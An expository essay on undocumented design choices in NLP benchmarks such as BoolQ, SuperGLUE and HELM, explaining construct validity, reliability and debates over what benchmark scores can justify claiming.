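# Undocumented design choices in NLP benchmarks and how they threaten construct validity

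## What a benchmark score is meant to show, and where design choices enter

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, these models are now mostly large language models, programs that take in and produce text. Researchers run a model on all the items, score each response and publish the average. Readers usually take this number as a measure of an ability, such as reasoning or language understanding. Measuring an ability this way requires many decisions. Any of them can affect what the score means, but benchmark papers leave many unexplained.

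Developers consult benchmark scores while building models, and companies advertise with them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. The review also reports that under the EU's AI Act, regulators rely on benchmarks to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and makers of high-risk systems rely on them to show that their products are accurate and secure. In the United States, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the national standards institute, NIST, links good evaluation practice to decisions about buying and installing AI systems. Scores also influence research priorities,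 and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that a weak link between a test and the ability in its title can misdirect research and leave policy without solid evidence.

### One item, from a search box to a published score

BoolQ (Boolean Questions) is a benchmark of yes/no questions about short passages. One item asks whether the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, have won a Stanley Cup. The Wikipedia passage mentions that the team has reached the finals once, losing to the Pittsburgh Penguins in 2016. The reference answer, the one that counts as correct, is "no". A reader has to infer this because it is not stated in the passage.

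Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built *BoolQ* from yes/no questions that people had typed into Google because they wanted the answer, not knowing the questions would be used in a test. A filter kept queries that were long enough and began with one of 13 words, such as "is", "did" or "have". Of these, they kept only questions for which a Wikipedia page appeared among the first five search results. An annotator then judged whether the question was clear and factual, searched the page for a passage that answered it, and marked the answer as yes or no. They discarded questions that the page did not answer. They divided the remaining 16,000 or so items into a large training set, a smaller development set, and a test set of about 3,200.

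Suppose the Sharks item landed in the test set. The model receives the question and the passage and returns "yes" or "no", earning one point only if it returns "no". The model's accuracy is its total points divided by the number of test items, so this item contributes about 0.03 of a percentage point. In 2019 the best model that Clark and colleagues trained reached 80.4%. A program that always answers "yes", the more common answer, would have scored 62%.

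The paper puts human accuracy at 90%, based on 110 items for which three of the authors agreed on answers together. The annotators' answers differed from theirs in 11 cases, of which six were debatable and five were mistakes. Clark and colleagues judged this good enough to rely on one annotator per item, which let them build a larger dataset. If the sample is typical, even a flawless reader would be marked wrong on about one item in ten.

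### The benchmarks that recur

BoolQ is also one of the eight tasks in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a harder successor to *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). *GLUE* combined nine existing English tasks into a single score, which was meant to favour models whose knowledge of language carries over from one task to another. *SuperGLUE* was created after models overtook the estimated score of non-expert humans on *GLUE* in little more than a year.

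*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) also includes BoolQ in its benchmark, HELM. It tests 30 models under the same conditions on 16 core "scenarios", such as answering questions or summarising news. Besides accuracy, it measures calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The quirks of BoolQ's filter and annotators therefore affect at least three published sets of scores.

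Two other benchmarks come up often. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) presents short scenes involving people from different social groups and asks questions that a model might answer by relying on a stereotype.

### The decisions along the way

Whoever builds or runs a benchmark makes the following decisions, roughly in this order, whether or not they write them down.

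1. Intended use: who will read the score, and what they will decide with it. A score that suits a comparison of research methods may be a poor guide for a hospital choosing software to summarise medical records.

2. Definition of the ability. Clark and colleagues present BoolQ as a test of inference, yet by their own classification 38.7% of the items they examined require only that the reader recognise a paraphrase. A score of 80% looks different if the ability is reading in general than if it is difficult inference.

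3. Source of the items. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can cope with large ones. Borrowing such an exam because it is to hand is an instance of convenience sampling: choosing items because they are easy to obtain, not because they represent the ability.

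4. Selection of items from that source. BoolQ's makers discarded questions that the Wikipedia page could not answer, so the score carries no information about whether a model notices when a passage is no help.

5. Adaptation, meaning how someone prepares the model for the test: instructions, worked examples in the prompt, or further training. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, did no better than constant "yes" answers until Clark and colleagues trained it on BoolQ's own training items. It then reached 76.7%, and 80.4% with an extra round of training on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The number describes the model and its preparation together. Prompts matter too: Liang and colleagues report that differences in wording and examples can move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

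6. Metric, the rule that turns a response into a score. Because 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", plain accuracy flatters a model that leans towards "yes". For CommitmentBank, another SuperGLUE task with uneven answers, Wang and colleagues added a second metric that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. For BoolQ they kept accuracy alone, "following the original work".

7. Aggregation, the rule that combines many scores into one. SuperGLUE's overall score is a plain average over its eight tasks, although one of them, the Winograd Schema Challenge (a test of what a pronoun refers to), has 146 test items and BoolQ has 3,245. One Winograd item therefore moves the overall score as much as 22 BoolQ items do.

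8. The claim. In their Stanford textbook, Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out that a benchmark may well support the statement that model A outscored model B on 500 multiple-choice questions and still not support the statement that A reasons better. The wider claim tends to win out in practice. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the NLP community came to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as "a general marker of progress", a good deal more than a result on eight or nine English tasks.

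### Constructs, validity and reliability

No instrument measures reasoning ability as directly as a tape measure measures height. Social scientists call a property like this a construct, meaning that they cannot observe it and have to infer it from behaviour. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) extends the term to the capabilities of language models. On this view, mathematical reasoning is the construct, and any particular set of mathematics problems is one imperfect measure of it.

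Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the stated construct. The idea comes from psychological and educational testing, and *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) applies it to NLP in a framework for designing and examining benchmarks. Truong and Koyejo stress that validity is a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the benchmark itself, so the same score can justify a modest inference but not an ambitious one.

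Validity evidence is any argument or observation that bears on whether a score measures what its makers say it measures. BoolQ reports some from training BERT to answer from the question alone and from the passage alone. These versions scored 64.5% and 66.7%, respectively, on the development set, where always answering "yes" scores 62.2%. A model that scores well above those figures is therefore probably relating the question to the passage, which is the minimum a reading test should require. The experiment cannot show whether the model does this by inference or by cruder word matching.

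Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, and a reliable benchmark can still be invalid. A program that answers "yes" to every question will score 62.3% on BoolQ's test set every time, even though it cannot read. Truong and Koyejo describe a hypothetical case that would be harder to spot. A coding benchmark has a split-half reliability of 0.95, which means that scores on one half of the items agree almost perfectly with scores on the other half. It then emerges that the benchmark's makers copied the problems from a popular tutorial site that was in the top models' training data. The benchmark measures memory for particular solutions, and rerunning it would not expose the fault. Reliability still matters, because a score that varies at random cannot track any ability.

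Four kinds of validity evidence matter for NLP benchmarks. Content validity concerns whether the items are relevant to the ability and cover its important parts. A "reasoning" benchmark made up only of arithmetic word problems leaves out causal and spatial reasoning, among other kinds. Someone who knows the subject has to check the items against the definition to find this gap, because nobody can tell from the scores alone what the test omits.

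Convergent validity is agreement between measures that should capture the same construct. Truong and Koyejo give the example of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). If both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Discriminant validity is weaker agreement between measures of different constructs, so GSM8K scores should track MATH scores more closely than they track scores on a test of common sense. If every benchmark correlated equally strongly with every other, the agreement between GSM8K and MATH would be poor evidence that either measures mathematics in particular.

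Criterion validity is agreement between a score and an outcome outside the test that the score is supposed to predict. For a coding benchmark, the outcome might be how much a model helps programmers in their daily work over several months. Such evidence is among the most persuasive, but it needs an outside measure that people trust. Truong and Koyejo note that anyone who already had a perfect measure of reasoning would not need the benchmark.

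### Three ways a choice can be undocumented

A design choice is any decision by a benchmark's makers or users that can change the score or its meaning. Many sound choices are never reported in a paper, so an undocumented choice is not necessarily wrong. The term "undocumented" also covers three different situations that need different fixes.

A benchmark's makers may not describe a design choice. HELM, for example, uses at most 1,000 items from each dataset, and Liu and colleagues could not find an explanation in the HELM paper of exactly how its makers picked them. Readers of the paper therefore cannot judge whether a different sample would have changed the models' ranking. Liu and colleagues examined only published papers, so the procedure may be clear from HELM's public code, but most people who see the score will never read that code.

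Benchmark makers may describe a design choice without giving a reason for it. One of HELM's measures of social bias counts words that its makers associate with demographic groups, such as the surnames Gomez and Martinez for "Hispanic", and compares the counts with an even split between the groups. The HELM paper sets out the groups and word lists clearly, but Liu and colleagues found little explanation of why the makers chose these groups or why an even split is the right standard. Another laboratory could reproduce the measurement exactly and still not know whether it captures bias, because showing that requires an argument for the choices rather than more description of them.

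Benchmark designers may also give a reason for a choice that nobody tested. Wang and colleagues weighted SuperGLUE's eight tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for doing otherwise. That may have been as good a reason as anyone had in 2019, but equal weighting is itself a judgement about how much each task contributes to language understanding. The SuperGLUE paper does not report whether different weights would change the ranking of models. Recomputing the averages with a few other sets of weights would have shown this.

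## Theoretical arguments: must a benchmark measure a defined ability?

Anyone who averages SuperGLUE's eight tasks into one score assumes that together the tasks measure something. The GLUE paper called this general language understanding. Critics have argued that no set of tasks could measure it, while defenders reply that benchmarks have driven progress whatever their flaws. Both may be right, because they have different uses of the score in mind. People can use a benchmark to rank methods, or to predict some other result that they can check, without deciding what ability it measures. But once they say it measures an ability such as reasoning, someone has to define reasoning and explain how a test of it should behave.

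### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a position paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and three colleagues, takes its title from a Sesame Street book. In the book, the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. After walking through exhibits such as the Carrot Room, he opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. The paper likens this museum to the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE, and to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition.

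1. Every benchmark is a finite set of data from particular places, times and people. GLUE and SuperGLUE are in English. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and about 1% from China.

2. For a finite set of tasks to stand for a broad ability, its makers would have to choose the tasks systematically, guided by some theory of what the ability consists of.

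3. The makers of these benchmarks chose largely from what was available. For the GLUE family, they gathered about 30 proposals from other researchers and filtered them partly on practical grounds, such as licences and awkward formats. The chosen tasks neglect pragmatics, which concerns what speakers mean beyond their literal words. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, an English word database built for another purpose.

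4. A high score therefore shows that a model does well on these tasks, and leaves open whether it has the general ability.

Step 1 alone would rule out far too much. A driving test covers one route on one morning, and examiners still infer from it how someone will drive elsewhere. They can do this because people broadly agree on what driving involves, so an examiner can tell whether a route left out something important. Nobody has a comparable inventory of language understanding. The argument therefore depends on steps 2 and 3, which describe a fault that more careful designers might be able to repair.

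Raji and colleagues do not think it can be repaired, even by adding more tasks. Their best reason is that understanding a sentence takes knowledge of the language, which is fairly self-contained, and also a good deal of knowledge about the world, which is not. GLUE tests the two together, and no list of items can cover everything there is to know about the world. A designer could respond by sampling from some agreed part of the world, such as the contents of Wikipedia, but the benchmark would then support claims only about that part. This is more or less what the paper recommends.

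The argument applies to benchmarks presented as general. It does not apply to the early tests of speech recognition and machine translation, which closely resembled the job that someone wanted a computer to do. By the same reasoning, BoolQ is also exempt as long as readers take the score to mean accuracy on yes/no questions from Google users, answered with a Wikipedia passage. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE tests something definite, the transfer between tasks that its makers intended it to test. They object to statements like Microsoft's in January 2021, when its DeBERTa model overtook the human score on SuperGLUE and the company announced "an important milestone toward general AI".

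Samuel Bowman, who helped build GLUE and SuperGLUE, and George Dahl took a more practical approach in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They set four requirements for a benchmark: a good score should imply good performance on the task, the labels should be correct, there should be enough items to detect real differences between models, and the benchmark should expose harmful social biases instead of rewarding them. A benchmark's maker can check the labels by having people redo them, and can calculate how many items are enough. Validity, the first requirement, is harder to check, and Bowman and Dahl admit in a passage that Raji and colleagues quote that they "know of no simple test" for it.

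### Giving a construct its meaning

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this problem in 1955. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe, and they called this web of relations a nomological network. On this view, defining reasoning means saying what else a good reasoner should be good at, what should not affect their performance, and which tests should reveal their ability.

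In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) applies this idea to language models and argues that researchers should draw the network before writing any test items. His example borrows from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account of human cognitive abilities. In that theory, reasoning is a broad capability made up of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. A benchmark maker would build a test for each task and combine the results into a reasoning score using weights from the theory, which SuperGLUE's makers could not do because they had no such theory.

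A small network of this kind yields predictions about how scores vary across a large group of models. The last column gives one possible reason for each prediction to fail.

| Scores to compare | Prediction | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two independently built tests of number sequences | Rise together closely | Some models saw one test's answers in training |
| Reasoning and working memory (holding information in mind while using it) | Rise together | The reasoning items are too short to need much memory |
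| Reasoning and emotional intelligence | Little or no relation | Both tests also reward careful reading of long passages |
| Reasoning and accuracy in filling in tax forms, if a buyer chooses models for that job | Rise together | The job depends on knowing tax rules |

Suppose someone runs 50 models through these tests and finds that reasoning scores rise as steeply with emotional intelligence as with working memory, so the third prediction fails. The reasoning benchmark may be at fault, because it sets its puzzles in long social scenes. Or the network may be wrong about language models, and abilities that are separate in people may develop from the same training in machines. The result fits both explanations, since the prediction relied on the theory and the tests together. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark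 makers are only beginning to adopt rigorous validation. A researcher could test this by rewriting the puzzles in symbols, without the social scenes, and checking whether the unwanted relation disappears.

Successful predictions also need careful interpretation. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) imagine a benchmark, IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. The same correlation would appear if all of these benchmarks mainly reflected model size and the amount of training data. A prediction is stronger evidence for a theory when it would probably fail if the theory were false. The expected lack of a relation between reasoning and emotional intelligence is therefore a harder test than another positive correlation.

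The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that even strong correlations are not enough. On his account, a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben replies that nobody can yet meet this standard for language models. Researchers who study the models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning. He adds that if a real cause did exist, it would normally produce correlations, so a benchmark should pass the network's checks in either case. This seems right, but it means the network is more useful for finding bad benchmarks than for confirming that a benchmark is valid.

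A theory of human abilities may also not be the right place to start. Freiesleben defends starting there by arguing that readers will understand "reasoning" as they do when they talk about people, whatever a benchmark's makers intended. A network for models may eventually have to differ from one for people.

### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, agree that such networks are vital and point out that AI research has no explicit one. They offer a framework for deciding what people can reasonably claim in the meantime. Because validity belongs to inferences and not to tests, as Cronbach and Meehl already held, the framework starts with the claim someone wants to make. The first question is whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook, or about a construct. The second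 is whether the benchmark measured that same thing or something else. If it measured something else, the third is whether the inference goes directly from one result to the other or relies on a construct to connect them.

The clearest case in which a benchmark does not have to measure a defined ability is when its scores are used to predict scores on another test. Suppose someone concludes that a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. They need to show that olympiad scores predict textbook scores, which doesn't require an agreed definition of mathematical reasoning. But if they conclude that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, they have to define mathematical reasoning, because there is no equivalent of the textbook score to check that conclusion against.

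The paper's main example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Question Answering), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims someone might base on the same high score.

The narrowest claim is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The benchmark measures almost exactly this. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts do much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialised knowledge. Doubts remain about coverage, because the writers may have favoured some subfields over others, and a change in the style of question might lower the score.

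A wider claim is that the model can answer graduate-level scientific questions in general, not just multiple-choice ones. This requires evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other assessments, such as graduate programme exams, and the GPQA paper provides no such evidence.

The widest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason, which would carry over to subjects outside any human speciality. This claim needs all the evidence that the narrower claims need, plus evidence that GPQA covers the main parts of reasoning, that its scores agree with those from other reasoning tests, and that they reflect more than memory for scientific facts. GPQA partly addresses the last requirement by letting non-experts use Google, so that looking up facts would not be enough. But the non-experts worked under a time limit, which makes their results hard to compare with a model's.

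The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's 2024 announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues do not conclude that GPQA is a bad benchmark or that the model could not reason. They considered only the evidence in the GPQA paper, and later studies could fill the gaps. They also describe their ratings of the three claims as subjective, so another reviewer might well rate the second more generously. Their framework adds to Raji's argument a way to keep the useful part of a benchmark, since researchers can reject one claim about a score and still accept another.

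### Tests made for people

Some benchmarks come with an interpretation because they began as exams or psychological tests for humans. Sühr and colleagues call it an ontological error, meaning a mistake about what kind of thing the test is measuring, to assume that a bar exam measures the same thing in a model as in a law graduate. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so even a reading of zero would not have its usual meaning.

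Their argument does not depend on models lacking intelligence or personality, which they say nobody can prove. It depends on how people make such tests. Psychologists try out the items on a sample from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and use the answers to work out how each item relates to the trait. If they want to use the test on another group, they have to check that these relations still hold. The property they look for is called measurement invariance:

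F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, y for a particular level of it, g for the group, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. The equation means that once we know how much of the trait someone has, knowing their group does not help us further predict how they will answer. If a student and a model are equally good at mathematics, but the model's training data included half of the exam, the model is more likely to get those questions right. The equation then fails, so equal scores no longer indicate equal ability.

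A humanlike score on a personality test can mislead, because a model can get one while contradicting itself. Many of these tests ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and include pairs with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". Scorers reverse the ratings for one statement in each pair, so that a 4 becomes a 2. A model that answers 4 to everything therefore averages 3 on a balanced set of statements. In one human reference sample, the averages for the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Sühr and colleagues report that models trained to follow instructions do contradict themselves in this way.

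They extend the worry to comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so if the score is a simple average over questions, a developer could raise it noticeably by training a model on legal questions. It would be odd to say that this had increased the model's general intelligence. Two models may also reach the same MMLU score in such different ways that the score does not mean the same thing for both.

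All this is a good reason not to assume that a model's score means what a person's would. The scores may still be useful, since someone could check whether bar exam results predict how well models draft legal documents and, if they do, use the exam for that purpose. The objection also matters little when BoolQ or SuperGLUE is used to compare models, since neither began as a test for people. It does apply to the human scores published with these benchmarks and to announcements that a model has surpassed them.

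### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), agrees with much of the criticism. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the standard complaints, including that researchers tune their models to the test and that results fail to carry over to the real world, and comments: "All of this is true." Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which introduces an October interview with him, repeats his description of benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". The mistake was publishing test sets for everyone to reuse when, according to statistical theory, they should be locked away. Hardt wants to know why the field progressed anyway.

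Hardt answers that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. A new set of photographs may be harder for every model, which lowers all the scores without changing the order of the models. Researchers found that models rank in much the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny images in ten classes. They also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web material, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

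This answers part of Raji's case. If a finite and rather arbitrary collection of photographs can predict which designs will do best on very different photographs, it contains information about more than itself. This also suggests that researchers who competed on ImageNet were not wasting their time on its peculiarities. But Raji and colleagues recall that chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on searching through possible moves and to neglect other approaches. A stable ranking covers only the methods that people tried, so it cannot show what they would have found if a different benchmark had led them to try others.

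Hardt defends a weaker claim than the one Raji and colleagues attack. Even if the designs at the top of the ImageNet ranking were the best available for recognising images, it would not follow that any of them understood what it saw. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* says that defenders of benchmarks value them as a compass, which shows the direction of progress, while critics attack their use as a certificate. Many decisions need the certificate. The machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. That person could not judge whether a mushroom classifier was accurate enough from knowing only that it was the best on the market.

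Hardt acknowledges that even benchmark rankings are less reliable for language models. The ImageNot experiment compared model designs trained on the same data. Companies train language models on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on more questions similar to those in the benchmark. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

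Hardt's second concern is with benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the benchmark orders models by their average rank. A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weak models that finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A falls from second to fourth on that task, its average rank becomes 2, and B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. SuperGLUE averages scores instead of ranks, so adding models cannot reorder it in this way. But Hardt concludes more generally that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to multi-task benchmarks of language models, which are the benchmarks people most often describe as measures of general ability.

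These arguments establish who must provide evidence and for which claims, but they can't establish that a particular benchmark fails. A researcher who reports that one model beat another on BoolQ need only describe the test and show that the difference was not due to chance. If the researcher also claims that the winner is better at inference, they must show that BoolQ's questions require inference and that scores on them behave as a measure of inference should. GLUE's makers may have picked their tasks largely for convenience and still produced a score that tracks something worth calling language understanding. To find out, we have to examine what benchmark makers wrote about their choices, and then the items and the scores.

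## Case studies of three benchmarks: BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM

Liu and colleagues asked the same 20 questions of the papers that introduced BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM. They concluded that benchmark makers usually describe what they did, less often explain why, and rarely test whether it worked. The papers mostly support this conclusion, but BoolQ's makers did more testing than Liu and colleagues give them credit for, and SuperGLUE's makers gave more explanation. The papers also report results that show how much an unexplained choice can change a score.

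### A framework from educational testing

The 20 questions belong to a framework called Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD). Liu and colleagues adapted it from evidence-centered design, which Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond set out in 2003 for writers of educational tests. In that approach, a test is a way of collecting evidence. An examiner cannot observe a student's reading comprehension directly, so she has to decide what a good reader would do differently from a poor one, write questions that bring out the difference, and decide how to interpret the answers.

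Mislevy and his co-authors divided this work into five parts. The examiner names the abilities to be measured and builds a pool of questions. She decides how students will see each question, including the font size, because a student who reads well may still fail a badly printed question. If the pool holds 100 questions and the exam has time for 20, she must choose which 20 to use and check that 20 are enough. Finally, she marks the answers and uses the marks to produce a result.

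ECBD has a module for each part.

| Module | What the designer decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which abilities to measure, and how to define them | General language understanding, in SuperGLUE |
| Content | Which items could bring out those abilities | Google questions with Wikipedia passages, in BoolQ |
| Adaptation | How to prepare the model | Five worked examples in the prompt, in HELM |
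| Assembly | Which of the available items to use | At most 1,000 per dataset, in HELM |
| Evidence | How to score a response and combine the scores | An equal-weight average of eight tasks, in SuperGLUE |

For each module, Liu and colleagues want designers to describe, justify and support their choice. If the examiner picks her 20 questions at random, she describes the choice by reporting this. She justifies it by arguing that 20 random questions are enough to separate good readers from poor ones, a hypothesis that could be false. To support this hypothesis, she might have some students answer all 100 questions and check that the short exam ranks them in nearly the same order. Support can also be theoretical, such as earlier work that defines the ability. A choice can be undocumented in three ways, because its description, justification or support can be missing.

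The worksheet starts with two questions about intended use: what kind of model or person will take the test, and who will use the results and for what purpose. It then has three questions on each of the first four modules and six on the evidence module, three on scoring a single response and three on combining the scores.

Two or three of the authors worked on each benchmark. One read the benchmark's paper twice, filling in the worksheet on the second reading, and the others checked the answers against the paper. They discussed inconsistencies until they agreed, and published the completed worksheets. They deliberately left out websites and code, partly to examine what benchmark makers report to their readers.

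### Who the scores are for

Liu and colleagues found little in any of the three papers about who should use the scores or how. HELM leaves this to users, who are expected to choose the scenarios and metrics that matter to them. That is reasonable for a benchmark with so many possible uses, but it makes people who know less about the benchmark responsible for the hardest part of validation. For example, HELM tests summarisation on news articles, so a hospital would have to find out for itself whether the scores carry over to patient records.

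The criticism is a little harsh on SuperGLUE. Wang and colleagues state that any system able to produce predictions for the tasks may take part, and that the score should measure progress towards general-purpose language technology for English. But they don't explain how to interpret the score. BERT averaged 69.0 across the tasks, a version with extra training on related datasets averaged 71.5, and human performance was estimated at 89.8. The paper offers no way to judge whether the 2.5-point gain from extra training reflects progress in understanding English or a better fit to a few datasets.

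Wang and colleagues did write this kind of guidance for Winogender, a supplementary test of gender bias in SuperGLUE. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun and measures how often a model treats both the same way. They warn that a good result does not show that a model is unbiased, although a poor result is clear evidence of bias. A model can get a perfect result by giving the same answer to everything, and they explain that their own models got nearly perfect results because the models were more or less guessing. A similar paragraph about the overall SuperGLUE score would have answered much of the criticism.

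Clark and colleagues say they wanted BoolQ to test inference and also valued its link to the practical task of answering people's yes/no questions. That task includes finding the relevant passage, which BoolQ supplies. Clark and colleagues suggest a later version in which the model would have to work with the whole document, partly because this would be closer to what users need. The current BoolQ is therefore easier to justify as a test of inference than as a test of the practical task.

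### What the scores are supposed to measure

One of SuperGLUE's eight tasks is COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives). In a typical item, someone's body casts a shadow over the grass, and the model must choose whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. Wang and colleagues call this a causal reasoning task but, as Liu and colleagues point out, do not define causal reasoning or explain how it relates to general language understanding.

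The closest the SuperGLUE paper comes to explaining its choice of tasks is a requirement that they test the ability "to understand and reason about texts in English". This makes reasoning part of what SuperGLUE measures, but the paper doesn't explain why it should be, or why reasoning about causes should make up an eighth of the score. The five other requirements, such as public data and automatic scoring, mostly determine whether a task is practical to include. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* had already made a similar criticism of treating these particular tasks as a measure of language understanding in general.

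A model that went from guessing on COPA to answering every item correctly would gain 6.25 points on SuperGLUE. Some readers would count that as better understanding of English, while others would say the model had learned about subjects such as shadows, since COPA's topics come partly from an encyclopedia of photography. More data would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides mean different things by understanding. SuperGLUE lacks a definition of the term, and until someone supplies one, nobody can say whether the score is distorted.

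Liu and colleagues object that HELM's definition of accuracy merges the ability with its measurement. Liang and colleagues use the word as "an umbrella term for the standard accuracy-like metric" of each scenario. For text classification, accuracy is the share of exact matches with the reference answers. For some question-answering tasks it is the overlap in words with a reference answer, and for summarisation it is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. If temperature were defined as whatever a thermometer showed, no thermometer could be wrong, and on HELM's definition ROUGE cannot be wrong about the accuracy of a summary.

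Liang and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, so they evidently judged summaries by something other than the automatic scores. They report that the automatic scores on HELM's two news datasets largely did not reflect the differences in quality they had observed. The HELM paper therefore contains evidence that a metric did not measure what readers would assume it measured. Three years earlier, Wang and colleagues had already kept some text-generation tasks out of SuperGLUE because of problems with ROUGE and similar metrics.

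HELM explains more openly how it chose which qualities to measure. It compiled a long list from the topics of interest at AI conferences, including accuracy, fairness, creativity and trustworthiness. It then kept the qualities that could be measured without knowing how a model was built or where people would use it. It excluded creativity and trustworthiness because they depend on social context. It kept bias, fairness and toxicity, although Liu and colleagues argue that these depend on context too.

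Liang and colleagues write that judging toxicity takes context and clarity about who is judging, and that their evaluation in HELM lacked both. They accepted a looser notion of toxicity so that they could measure it in the same way everywhere. They describe this choice and explain it by what was feasible across many scenarios, but that does not show that the resulting number measures toxicity well in any one of them.

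*L2-Bench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, describes the ability it tests more fully. It measures how well language models help to design lessons for people learning English as a second language. It divides this ability into 12 competencies and 31 narrower ones, covers only British and American English, and rules out any claim about whether students learn more. A language teacher could read the list of competencies and object that something is missing. But the list alone does not show that these are the right 31 competencies, which would take the kind of support that Liu and colleagues ask for.

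### BoolQ as a test of social bias

One of the qualities HELM reports for BoolQ is social bias, which it measures by counting the words in a model's responses that appear on its lists for social groups. Liu and colleagues found no explanation of why questions collected to test reading should reveal bias.

The general reason Liang and colleagues give for measuring bias outside special bias tests is that they want to know how a model behaves in the situations where people would use it, and whether better accuracy comes with a loss in some other quality. This is sensible for summaries, which may mention many people, but hard to apply to BoolQ, where the HELM paper describes the output as "yes" or "no". Neither word is on any of the lists, so a model that answers every question in the required form produces nothing to count. Only responses that ignored the form could contribute, and those would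 be an odd sample for judging bias.

HELM leaves these measures out for MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests. According to Liang and colleagues, most such omissions concern measures that are not well defined for the scenario, for example because the model does not generate text. The same reasoning seems to exclude BoolQ. Liu and colleagues treat the use of these measures on BoolQ as a choice that lacks a justification, but the problem is probably worse, since no justification could make a one-word answer informative about how often a model mentions women or Hispanic people. The effect on HELM's published results depends on how the software handles an empty count.

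HELM is more careful with two other choices, where a reader can follow the argument from the data to the quality being measured. To test whether models notice a change that matters, it uses only altered BoolQ items in which the right answer switches. For a separate test of social bias, it uses BBQ instead of two better-known datasets because an earlier study had found extensive problems with those, though the paper notes that BBQ might share some of them.

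### How the model is prepared

Liu and colleagues observe that BoolQ and SuperGLUE do not prescribe how to adapt a model. SuperGLUE's stated policy was to let entrants use almost any method and train on almost any data, provided that they did not use the test items in development or share information across test items. Entrants can submit at most two sets of predictions a day and six a month, which makes it harder to tune a system to the hidden answers.

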